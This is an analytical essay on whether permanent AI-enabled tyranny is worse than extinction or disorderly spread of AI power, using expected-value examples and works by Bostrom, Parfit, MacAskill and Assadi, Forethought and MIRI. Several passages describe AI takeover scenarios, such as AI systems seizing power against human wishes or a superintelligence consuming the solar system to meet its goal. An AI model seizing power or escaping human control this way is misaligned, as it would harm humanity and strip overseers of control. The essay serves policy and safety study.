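# How Bad Permanent Dystopia Is Compared with Human Extinction and the Disorderly Spread of AI Power

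## The outcomes being compared

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could go badly for humanity in several very different ways. All humans could die. A ruler or a small group could use AI to take power over the whole world and never lose it. Powerful systems could create vast numbers of suffering minds. Or many governments, companies and private groups could acquire dangerous AI, fight one another with it, and leave survivors in a wrecked world. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which would be worst, and the disagreement matters in practice because a measure that guards against one outcome can make another more likely. It helps to compare the outcomes by who is alive afterwards, how their lives go, and whether anyone can still reverse what has happened.

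### Four outcomes

Extinction means the death of all humans. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives an early example of how AI could cause it. People ask a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing everyone, including the person who posed the problem. No one wanted this, but the builders overlooked what the machine would do to reach the goal they gave it.

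AI systems may survive after every human has died, which complicates the meaning of "extinction". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so the replacement of humans by thriving artificial minds would not count as extinction in his sense. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Hilary Greaves likewise holds that such a replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have the intelligence and the capacity for feeling that make humans special. Most people would presumably still mind that every human had died. It is safer to use "extinction" only for the death of every human, and to describe separately what happens to AI systems and other life.

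A permanent dystopia is a global order that is very bad for most people living in it and has become practically impossible to reverse. This irreversibility is usually called lock-in. The main form of permanent dystopia is permanent tyranny. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers addressing large global problems, describes one way it could come about. A dictator who already dominates the world gives an AI system full control of the army, the surveillance network and the cyber defenses, and instructs it to keep pursuing his goals after his death. Digital error correction keeps those goals from drifting, so the regime continues unchanged when he dies. Billions of people may live under a state that demands their complete subservience, without the hope that a succession crisis will end it.

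In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize decisive power. In an AI takeover, the AI systems themselves seize power against human wishes. They might kill everyone or leave humans alive under conditions that no human chose, so an AI takeover could also produce a dystopia.

The victims of astronomical suffering need not be human. The risk of such suffering is called an s-risk. *S-risks* (2017), a talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on this problem, defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. In one of the talk's examples, an AI has a trivial goal, making paperclips, and enormous power to pursue it. The AI runs "worker" programs that learn from something like pain, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate. It doesn't want to hurt the programs, but it has no reason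 to stop.

The example depends on whether software can feel, which DiGiovanni acknowledges is philosophically controversial in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. DiGiovanni sorts s-risks into incidental ones, like the worker programs, agential ones, where somebody intends the harm, and natural ones, which arise without any agent's intervention, as most wild animal suffering does.

Disorderly proliferation is the spread of powerful AI to many actors without effective rules. It could lead to misuse, destructive competition and war, but people most often compare tyranny with a conflict that leaves survivors. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes tools that might let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions, and weapons that give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. AI could conceivably supply both at once. In one hypothetical case, a dozen states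 have comparable AI systems, and each fears that a rival's new weapons could disarm it within hours. One of them strikes during a border crisis, and the war draws in the rest. In the confusion, a small militant group designs a pathogen with an AI system's help and releases it. A quarter of the world's people die and industry stops on several continents, but about six billion people survive.

Bostrom calls a disaster of this size "civilizational devastation". *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his article, defines this as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The imagined war easily exceeds that threshold but still leaves most of humanity alive. It starts from a race between leading AI powers. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and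 International Security* (2025) predicts that this race, above all between the United States and China, will intensify as artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) comes closer.

On the three questions the outcomes compare as follows.

| Outcome | Who is alive? | How do their lives go? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans; AI systems or other life may remain | No human lives; any successors could live well, live badly or feel nothing | No |
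| Permanent dystopia | Humans, perhaps billions | Very badly for most, though not necessarily in agony | No, by definition |
| Astronomical suffering | Vast numbers of feeling beings, perhaps mostly digital; humans may or may not be among them | Terribly for those who suffer; others may be happy | The definition leaves this open |
| Disorderly conflict with survivors | Many humans, perhaps most | Badly for years or generations | Perhaps, if civilization recovers |

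The last column is the hardest to fill in for any real event. Greaves points out that even if an AI-backed world dictatorship seemed almost certain to last, an observer just after the takeover could not know that it would. The severity of a regime doesn't show whether it will be permanent either. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population, according to 80,000 Hours, but ruled for only four years. Bostrom's 2002 paper counts a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an "endurable" disaster, extremely horrible but one from which humanity could eventually recover, and puts a world war fought with conventional weapons in the same category. If the Reich lasted forever, it would belong in a different category, even if daily life under it were the same.

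### Where the outcomes overlap

The subjects of a locked-in world government could suffer very little or a great deal. At the mild end, Bostrom cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a picture of a regime that permanently limits human development. Huxley's citizens are mostly drugged and content. Their world wastes humanity's potential, but it is doubtful whether it is "very bad for most of those who live in it". A harsher regime could make billions miserable for millennia and still might not be an s-risk, which would require far more suffering than all that has occurred in Earth's history, including that of animals. A tyranny that created and tormented trillions of digital subjects could reach that threshold.

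Suffering can also reach that scale without tyranny. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) describes a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. There would be only one sufferer for every ten billion happy beings, but the sufferers would outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by a factor of roughly a hundred trillion. The essay classes this as an s-risk but not an existential risk, because nearly all of the future's potential survives. In the paperclip example, by contrast, the humans may already be dead when the worker programs start to suffer, in which case the outcome includes both extinction and astronomical suffering.

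Disorder differs from the other outcomes because war is temporary. Bostrom remarked in 2013 that war between major powers would probably not go on forever, and that a treaty or a conquest would end it. A war may kill everyone, or one side may win outright and rule the rest. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the possibility of a ruthless faction threatening to create suffering to extort concessions from a compassionate one. The faction may then carry out the threat. Greaves mentions a further case that fits none of the four outcomes, in which people survive a nuclear war at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns.

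The survivors of the war might instead rebuild. How bad the war was overall then depends on recoverability, meaning both the chance that civilization regains its prospects and how good the recovered future would be. People who agree on the death toll can still disagree completely about recoverability.

### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

Much of the literature starts from the definition in Bostrom's 2002 paper, under which a risk is existential if it threatens to wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The 2013 version refers to potential "for desirable future development", which makes it clearer that the definition includes a value judgment.

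The definition has two halves, and an outcome that meets either one qualifies. Extinction with nothing intelligent left behind meets the first. Permanent tyranny meets the second, since people live on but have lost nearly everything they could have become. Bostrom's 2002 catalogue of existential risks explicitly includes a "repressive totalitarian global regime" along with the runaway calculating machine. In 2013 he sorted the risks into four classes:

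- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the limits of what technology allows;
- flawed realization, in which humanity gets there in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed";
- subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes wrong for good.

In Nick Bostrom's classification of existential catastrophes, a tyranny that froze technology would be a case of stagnation, and one that perfected technology but put it to terrible use would be a flawed realization. He calls these failures "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, and his practical rule is to maximize the chance of avoiding all of them.

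Bostrom reaches this result because he measures a catastrophe mainly by the good future it destroys. Suppose, with arbitrary numbers, that a flourishing future is worth 100, an empty one 0, a stagnant world 5 and a miserable tyranny minus 40. Extinction then loses 100, stagnation 95 and the tyranny 140. These losses are far from equal, but all are drastic and belong to the same class. Someone who sees value in bare survival might value the tyranny at plus 3 instead and so prefer it to extinction, but both would still belong to that class.

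A 2016 essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk calls Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe unfortunate because it groups vast suffering with extinction, which many value systems would regard as the lesser evil. The objection applies to using the definition as a ranking, which Bostrom does not quite do. He allows that an existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen, which is possible only if some existential catastrophes are worse than others.

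Greaves explores definitions that use premature extinction as a benchmark and classify an event as existential if it is about as bad or worse. She acknowledges that the benchmark is open to dispute. It is unclear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" views, which tie the value of an outcome to how it affects particular people, and views that give strong priority to preventing suffering are less likely to imply that extinction is bad. She expects that people with such views would probably still regard a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. There is therefore fairly broad agreement that both outcomes should be avoided, but this does very little to settle which to avoid first.

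### From concentration to diffusion

Control over AI also ranges from concentration, where one actor or a very small group controls the most capable systems, to diffusion, where many independent actors control systems of comparable capability. In a set of five scenarios for advanced AI, the Centre for Future Generations uses the concentration of development and the speed of progress as the two axes.

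Most realistic arrangements lie in between. A coalition of states could develop the most capable AI jointly and require the consent of several members before anyone used it for military purposes. In a regulated oligopoly, a handful of companies would hold comparable systems, while a public authority licensed and inspected them and could shut any of them down. An arrangement can be more concentrated than its label or charter suggests. If all of the coalition's data centers are in one member's territory, for example, that member may be able to ignore the others. Wide use is also not the same as diffusion, because a company can sell its AI to billions of customers and keep the strongest version for itself. Companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

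That article illustrates how far the world could move along the scale. It reports that no country currently accounts for more than a quarter of world output, and no company for as much as 1 percent. In its fictional scenario, a firm called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development under one council, and Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2035, nearly every briefing, news analysis and policy draft passes through software controlled by Apex and one other company. Their executives could seize power openly but do not need to. The article also lists forces that push the other way, including strong commercial competition and the possibility that self-accelerating AI progress stalls, allowing those behind to catch up.

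Either end of the scale could avoid disaster, since the Apex executives might govern decently and a hundred holders of powerful AI might keep the peace under rules that they all obey. The dispute is about which risks each end tends to raise. Concentration seems to raise the risk of tyranny, because a ruler with an AI workforce no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and because those in power would probably use the same AI to entrench themselves. Diffusion seems to raise the risk of disorder. Bostrom argued in 2013 that civilization could not last if some technology gave many individuals immense destructive power and no defense existed, because somebody in any large population will use such power. Either tendency could fail to hold, since a race to become the single controller could itself start a war, and a war among many could leave a single victor.

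Suppose governments are considering an international agency with the power to inspect every large data center in the world and shut down any AI system it has not approved. The agency might well prevent a catastrophic war or a man-made plague, but a would-be tyrant who captured it would already have most of the tools of control he needed. 80,000 Hours describes this tension in global institutions in its article on totalitarianism, and says it is unsure how to trade off the dangers. Whether to create the agency depends on how likely each danger is with and without it, and on how much worse, if at all, an endless tyranny would be than the war or plague.

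## How a ranking becomes a choice between concentrating and spreading AI power

Governments deciding on the inspection agency need to judge which outcome is worse, how much worse it is, and how likely each policy makes each outcome. Suppose the agency lowered the chance of a great war by twenty percentage points and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by one. Someone who thinks tyranny is twice as bad as the war should probably support the agency, but someone who thinks it is a thousand times as bad should not, even though both rank tyranny as worse. The standard method is to give every outcome a number for how good or bad it is, multiply that number by the outcome's probability under a policy, and add up the results. The sum is the policy's expected value, and the policy with the higher expected value is better.

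### A worked example

Let a good future be worth 1 and extinction 0. These values are a convention, like using the freezing and boiling points of water to set the Celsius scale. Two other values, L and R, remain open.

L is the value of a permanent dystopia on a scale where extinction is 0 and a flourishing future is 1. A dystopia with an L of 0.5 is half as good as a flourishing future, and one with a negative L is worse than extinction. The miserable tyranny in the earlier illustration, worth −40 when a flourishing future was worth 100, has an L of −0.4. The scale has no lower limit, so L could be −10 or −10,000.

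R is the value of a conflict that leaves survivors, including everything that comes after it. If someone thinks the survivors have a 90 percent chance of regaining everything humanity could hope for before the war, and that the other outcomes are worth nothing, they would set R at 0.9. This leaves out the suffering of the war itself.

Setting extinction at 0 assumes that nothing good or bad follows it, so anyone who expects thriving AI successors needs a separate number for that case. L can include the risk of astronomical suffering. If a dystopia would ordinarily be worth 0.2 but has a 1 percent chance of producing torment worth −1,000, then L is about −9.8.

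The probabilities in the next table are invented. They show how the method works and are not estimates of anything.

| Outcome | Value | Probability under concentration | Probability under diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1 | 84% | 68% |
| Permanent dystopia | L | 10% | 2% |
| Extinction | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Conflict with survivors | R | 1% | 20% |

In this invented world concentration halves the risk of extinction and nearly abolishes the risk of a great war, but it makes permanent dystopia five times as likely. Its expected value is 0.84 + 0.10L + 0.01R, and that of diffusion is 0.68 + 0.02L + 0.20R. Subtracting the second from the first gives concentration's advantage:

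0.16 + 0.08L − 0.19R

Concentration is the better policy when this number is positive. If R is 0.9, L must be above about 0.14, so a dystopia would need to keep at least a seventh of the value of a flourishing future to be worth risking for fewer wars and a lower risk of extinction. If R is 0.5, concentration is better unless L is below about −0.81, so it remains the better policy even if a dystopia would be considerably worse than extinction.

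Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.5 alone moved the break-even point by almost a whole unit, roughly the distance between a flourishing future and none at all. On these numbers, people's views of how well the world would recover from a war matter as much as their views of tyranny, though arguments about concentration tend to focus on tyranny. Reasonable values of L and R depend on evidence about how long regimes last and how societies rebuild, which later sections take up.

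The break-even point also need not be zero, where dystopia and extinction are equally bad. With R at 0.9, a person with an L of 0.1 thinks dystopia slightly better than extinction but should still choose diffusion. With R at 0.5, a person with an L of −0.5 thinks dystopia clearly worse than extinction and should choose concentration, while someone with an L of −2 also thinks dystopia worse but should choose diffusion. So knowing that somebody "would rather be dead than enslaved", or the reverse, isn't enough to tell which they should choose.

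### Do rankings matter more than probabilities?

Disagreements about concentration can depend on forecasts as well as values. In the example, if R stays at 0.9 but concentration carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, the same as diffusion, its chance of a good future drops to 79 percent. Concentration's advantage then becomes 0.11 + 0.08L − 0.19R, and the break-even value of L rises from about 0.14 to about 0.76.

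This change of five percentage points in extinction risk reverses the choice for someone with an L of 0.5. Concentration was ahead by 0.029 and is now behind by 0.021. For someone with an L of −1, diffusion was already ahead and is now further ahead. Even removing the risk of extinction under concentration would not change this person's choice. The claim that rankings matter more therefore holds only for some rankings.

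It is closest to true when L may be very negative. If L is −10, R is still 0.9, and the table's original figures for concentration hold, diffusion would remain the better policy even if it led to extinction 78 percent of the time and never to a good future. Two people could therefore disagree widely about the risk of extinction and still both choose diffusion.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi of Forethought, describes a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Such a future could always be made worse by making it bigger, so badness seems to have no floor. Suppose that goodness does have a ceiling, and that a happy civilization of a hundred billion people on and around Earth would already come close to it. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If all of them were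 devoted to suffering, the result would be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the best future is above it. Anyone who gave that outcome more than a one in 10²² chance would then have to regard humanity's survival as bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi present this as a difficulty for the view that goodness has a ceiling, rather than as a reason to welcome extinction. Some people will take it as a reason to distrust expected value when the numbers get this large, which is a problem for any method of choosing between rankings.

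When L is very negative, the choice depends on which policy makes dystopia more likely, and most other forecasts become unimportant. If good safeguards cut concentration's risk of dystopia from 10 percent to 2 percent, with the difference going to good futures, the person with an L of −10 would favor concentration. The switch happens at about 2.6 percent. The same extreme dislike of tyranny would also count in favor of concentration if diffusion were more likely to lead to tyranny, for example because a war among many powers would leave a single victor with no one to restrain him.

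The example assumed that concentration halves the risk of extinction, but people disagree about whether it lowers the risk at all. When they do, the choice depends more on forecasts. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares several Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a single centralized one. Merging them would reduce the race between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to get ahead, but it could also prompt China to speed up and centralize its own effort. One project would probably have better security than several, but it would also be a more tempting target for theft. Competing companies also sometimes compete on safety, for example by scrutinizing each other's systems, which a monopoly has no reason to do. The paper concludes that centralization could either raise or lower the risk of AI takeover.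 *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case for worrying about a single dominant project, concedes that decentralized development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

Suppose concentration raised the risk of extinction to 15 percent, compared with 10 percent under diffusion, and its chance of a good future fell to 74 percent. At an R of 0.9, L would have to exceed 1.39 for concentration to be the better choice, which would absurdly make dystopia better than a flourishing future. Given these forecasts, everyone with this R should therefore choose diffusion, wherever they rank dystopia.

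In the 2024 note, Forethought's best guess is that centralizing is probably net bad because it would concentrate power, though Forethought stresses that this is very uncertain. The guess depends partly on a forecast that the chance of disaster from AI systems with goals nobody intended is less than 10 percent, and Forethought acknowledges that it has not modeled the trade-off between this danger and the concentration of power. A reader who put the chance at 40 percent, and who believed that a single project would cut it substantially, could share all of the note's values and still favor centralizing.

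The probabilities also depend on how AI power is concentrated. According to the 2024 note, the difference between good and bad versions of a centralized project matters much more than the difference between one project and several. A bad version would be an unchecked monopoly run by a few people with great influence over the US government. In a good one, outsiders could inspect the project and many companies could sell access to its models. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the first AGI project could gain enough of an advantage to become a de facto world government, several democratic governments should control it jointly, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It also argues that this arrangement should expire after a set number of years.

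If such safeguards lowered concentration's risk of dystopia in the original table from 10 percent to 4 percent, its chance of a good future would rise to 90 percent. With R at 0.9, the break-even value of L would then fall from about 0.14 to −2.45. Many people who opposed concentration because they feared tyranny would now have reason to support it, even if they still thought tyranny was just as bad. But safeguards might not be able to lower the risk this much. The 2024 note finds no plan that seems nearly robust enough to stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

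### When good futures are not equally good

So far, a good future has been worth exactly 1 under either policy. But a world that avoids every catastrophe may still turn out better or worse, and how it distributed power along the way could affect which. MacAskill and Assadi's paper is mainly about this possibility. They argue against "maxipok", Bostrom's practical rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

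The paper splits the impact of an action into two parts. Write P for the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs and K for the expected value of the future if none does. Let P₀ and K₀ be their values under a baseline in which one simply wastes one's time or money, and P₁ and K₁ their values if one takes the action. Then the gain in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second term, trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok is good advice if the second term is always small compared with the first.

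Their main counterexample is a strong world government. In it, new biological weapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments unite, the risk of extinction from such an attack this century drops from 1 percent to 0. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable from then on. If the original future is worth 1, existential impact is 0.01 × 1, a gain of one percentage point, and trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), a loss of five. Maxipok therefore recommends a world government that produces a net loss of four points. The result also depends on the forecast of extinction risk, since the government would be worth having if it removed a risk of more than 5 percent.

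A loss of this size could easily change the result in the worked example. Under the original probabilities, concentration was ahead by 0.029 for the person with an L of 0.5 and an R of 0.9. If the good futures under concentration were worth 0.95 instead of 1, concentration would lose 0.042 and diffusion would be ahead. Those futures would be somewhat less free or less varied than they might have been, but no one in them would have become a tyrant.

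MacAskill and Assadi's formula also leaves out any difference in value between tyranny and extinction, because it in effect gives every catastrophe a value of zero. A shorter version of the argument, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as human extinction would, which amounts to setting L near 0. Someone with an L of −10 would value the average catastrophe in the table at about −6.7 under concentration, where two thirds of the catastrophes are dystopias, and at about −1.7 under diffusion, where most are extinctions. This person's choice depends mainly on which kind of catastrophe happens, so a full calculation would have to include that alongside the two terms in the paper.

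### Do futures fall into just two classes?

Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or close to worthless and no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it. It looks doubtful, though, because the value of a world under a permanent dictator could fall almost anywhere between very bad and very good, depending on what he wanted.

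One argument is that any civilization good enough to survive may gradually reach a near-best state. A dictator could prevent this, because he might learn what is morally best and not care, or make sure that he never heard the arguments that could change his mind. Another argument is that value has a low upper limit, so most surviving civilizations would come close to the maximum. But value may still have no lower limit, as the case of the tortured beings suggests, and bad futures would then vary enormously in value instead of clustering near zero.

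A third argument holds that the best use of resources might produce thousands of times more value than almost any other use, so futures devoted to anything else would be worth practically nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this premise, but they don't think it would establish Dichotomy, because different groups may divide the resources of space among themselves. If one group put 30 percent of the resources to the best use and the other groups did something nearly worthless with the rest, the future would have about 30 percent of its possible value, and a different division would give a different figure. This reply works best if there are few groups. If thousands of groups each settled their own territory, good and bad choices might average out to about the same total in most futures, and the overall result would be harder to influence.

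MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument appeals to uncertainty about which of these theories is right. Averaging a two-peaked distribution of values with a flatter one gives a distribution with considerable weight in the middle. They acknowledge that this is too simple, because if the best futures would be vastly better on the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories could dominate the average. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to theories that posit more extreme values, and so on without end, so they take this as a reason not to rely on it.

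Owen Cotton-Barratt objected to all this when a summary appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* points out that Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which will sometimes give the wrong answer, so a single counterexample like the world government does not refute it. On this view, maxipok should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with the other rules that people might realistically follow. This seems right, but the people deciding on an inspection agency or a single AGI project face a particular case. A rule that is reliable on average could still mislead them, especially when the proposed way of lowering the risk of extinction is to concentrate power.

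He also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy. He thinks most lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10 percent as good as it would have been without them. If so, most harmful lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes. A world government that permanently entrenched authoritarian control would then typically destroy more than 90 percent of the future's value, not 5 percent, so someone following maxipok would reject it too. Cotton-Barratt allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

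Neither side has much evidence on how common the intermediate cases would be. If they are rare, the table's four outcomes are a fair approximation, and both sides can focus on L, R and the probabilities. If they are common, someone who favors concentration because it gives an 84 percent chance of a good future still has to say how good those futures would be and whether the people living in them could later correct the founders' mistakes.

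## The view that extinction is worst

Some people would accept an inspection agency with sweeping powers because they think nothing could be worse than everyone dying. The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the bigger difference is between peace and the 99 percent war. He believed the difference between the two wars is very much bigger.

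The war that kills 99 percent of today's roughly eight billion people would leave about 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany. Killing them too would add only one death for every 99 that came before. Parfit thought killing these survivors would be so terrible because they could have had descendants.

### The argument from the size of the future

Parfit wrote that Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and that civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, less than a second would have passed. In a 2013 article, Bostrom estimated how many people could live in that time. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived for about a century, some 10¹⁶ people could still be born, more than a million for each person now alive.

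In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom asked whether it matters more to settle space soon or to make sure it happens at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up at most 1 percent of the available time. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore be worth that delay. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed, which fits his maxipok rule.

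The size of the future makes extinction bad only if two other things are true. The lives in it would have to be good on the whole, since a billion years of misery would be no loss. It must also count as a loss when good lives never begin, even though nobody exists to be deprived of them. People with person-affecting views reject this second claim, and many of them give no weight to the 10¹⁶ people who would never be born.

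Parfit's comparison also requires the survivors to have a good chance of recovering. Suppose peace is worth 1 and extinction 0, leaving aside the harm of the deaths themselves. If the survivors of the 99 percent war have a 90 percent chance of regaining everything, the war reduces expected value by 0.1, and killing the survivors reduces it by another 0.9. If their chance is 50 percent, the two reductions are equal. Below 50 percent, the first is bigger, as the majority Parfit disagreed with believed, though probably not for the reason most of them had in mind.

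### Equally bad, or worse?

None of this is about tyranny. A permanent dystopia leaves people alive and able to have descendants, so it's not obvious which of Parfit's wars it resembles. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) counts both permanent dystopia and extinction as existential catastrophes, as Bostrom does. Ord's estimate of about a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century therefore includes some futures in which humans survive.

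Ord's grouping supports the claim that extinction and permanent dystopia are about equally bad. If nearly all the value of the future depends on what free and flourishing people would do with it, both outcomes lose nearly all of that value, and L, the value of a permanent dystopia, is close to 0. Whether L is 0.03 or −0.03 would hardly matter for most decisions.

The claim that extinction is worse requires L to be clearly above 0, and its defenders can give two reasons. The first is that life under tyranny may still be worth living. Most people who lived under Stalin or Mao presumably wanted to go on living, and they had friends, children and jokes, even though they also had to live with informers. This is some evidence, but not very strong, because fear of death can make people want to live even when their lives contain more bad than good, and a future ruler with better tools might be much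 crueler.

The other reason is that life under tyranny may improve. A regime that nobody can remove could still become richer or less brutal, which would raise L. More often, people who give this reason mean that the regime might fall, in which case they doubt that it is permanent. Suppose a new world dictatorship looks unbreakable but has a 20 percent chance of eventually collapsing and giving way to a future worth 0.8. Someone who gives permanent tyranny an L of −0.1 should value this dictatorship at 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08, and so should prefer it to extinction. With an L of −10, the same sum gives −7.84, and the chance of collapse is far too small to make the dictatorship better than extinction.

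Either claim limits how much extra tyranny one should accept for a lower risk of extinction. During the Cold War people argued about whether it was "better to be red than dead". The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) described how someone who thought so might favor a policy that made nuclear war less likely and Soviet domination more likely, provided the second change was not significantly greater than the first. The proviso can be made exact. If a policy lowers the risk of extinction by p and raises the risk of permanent dystopia by q, with good futures making up the difference, its expected value changes by

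(p − q) + qL

This is positive when q is less than p/(1 − L), for any L below 1. If L is 0, the rise in tyranny must be smaller than the fall in extinction. If L is 0.1, the rise can be about 11 percent larger than the fall, and it can be twice as large only if L is at least 0.5.

### Reasons that do not depend on total happiness

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their total happiness minus their total suffering, so it counts the loss of 10¹⁶ happy lives as enormous. Parfit argued that people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness would also agree with him about extinction. They care about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", meaning the sciences, the arts and progress toward a just world community, and they expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries. Parfit thought his own subject, ethics, might have the most progress left to make,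 since by his account many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960.

The ideal goods do not clearly make extinction worse than tyranny, though. A ruler who punished free inquiry could end moral philosophy about as thoroughly as extinction would, and a locked-in tyranny by definition rules out a just world community. Some of the arts and sciences might survive under tyranny, as they did in the Soviet Union. Someone who cares mainly about these goods has good reason to think extinction and permanent tyranny are about equally bad, and less reason to think extinction is much worse.

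Unlike permanent dystopia, sudden extinction would kill everyone alive, some eight billion people with plans and families. Almost every moral view counts that as a terrible wrong, whatever it implies about people who are never born. Extinction would also end projects that generations share, such as keeping a language alive or curing a hereditary disease, which people take up partly because they expect others to continue them. If the people now alive would rather live under a dictator than die, a person-affecting view can rank extinction as worse than tyranny without counting the loss of future generations.

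This defense gives up part of what Parfit wanted, because if only deaths count, a war that kills 99 percent of people is already 99 percent as bad as extinction. It also gives little reason to object to an extinction in which people freely stop having children and nobody dies early. Many people who give no weight to happy lives that never begin still think it bad when miserable lives begin. For them, a tyranny that was cruel enough and lasted long enough would be worse than extinction, because extinction ends eight billion lives once, while the tyranny adds new victims in every generation.

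### What the ranking implies for AI

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little. In TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

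Parfit's comparison helps explain how somebody could believe this. A full nuclear exchange might kill billions but would probably leave survivors. Yudkowsky expects a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill every human and all other biological life, leaving no one to learn from the mistake. In a later addendum, he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. The attack on the data center would use conventional weapons, though he was prepared to risk nuclear retaliation by its owner. He conceded that such a treaty would rest on force and might lead to sanctions that starve families, and he invited critics to argue that it was not worth the harm.

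Yudkowsky's article treats extinction as worse than nuclear war but does not compare it with tyranny. He has little reason to make that comparison, because he thinks superhuman AI is a technology that "can have no true owner", and that a government that built it to rule the world would die with everyone else. People who think a builder could keep control also have to weigh the danger of tyranny, which he largely leaves out.

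Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the case for an international ban at greater length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a companion page, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that a state which understood the danger would have no reason to cheat. A leader who believed superintelligence offered a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might gamble on it, but they think the real odds are far worse. They accept using military force against states that press ahead anyway, and even war if those states escalate.

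The most detailed plan for a ban comes from four other MIRI researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than the computing used for several well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about half a million dollars, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for ten years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of nearly 60,000, and inspectors might eventually have to monitor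 home computers.

These are strong powers, and ranking extinction worst helps to justify them. Suppose a ban would lower the chance of extinction from 90 percent to 10. By the formula above, someone with an L of 0 should accept any increase of less than 80 percentage points in the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. If the ban eliminated a 10 percent risk, the same person should accept only an increase of less than 10 points. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the willingness to tolerate so much enforcement comes mostly from the forecast of how likely extinction is without a ban.

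A ban also concentrates a different kind of power than a single AI project would. It lets a central body stop people from building superintelligence, but gives nobody a superintelligence to use. Under the book's companion treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, every party gives up the technology, including the most powerful states. The treaty sets up an agency with an executive council of 15 members, each with one vote. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten are elected for two-year terms. In an emergency, the director-general can tighten some limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The agency's inspectors and lists of chips would be dangerous in the hands of an official who tried to misuse them, but that official would not have an army of obedient machines.

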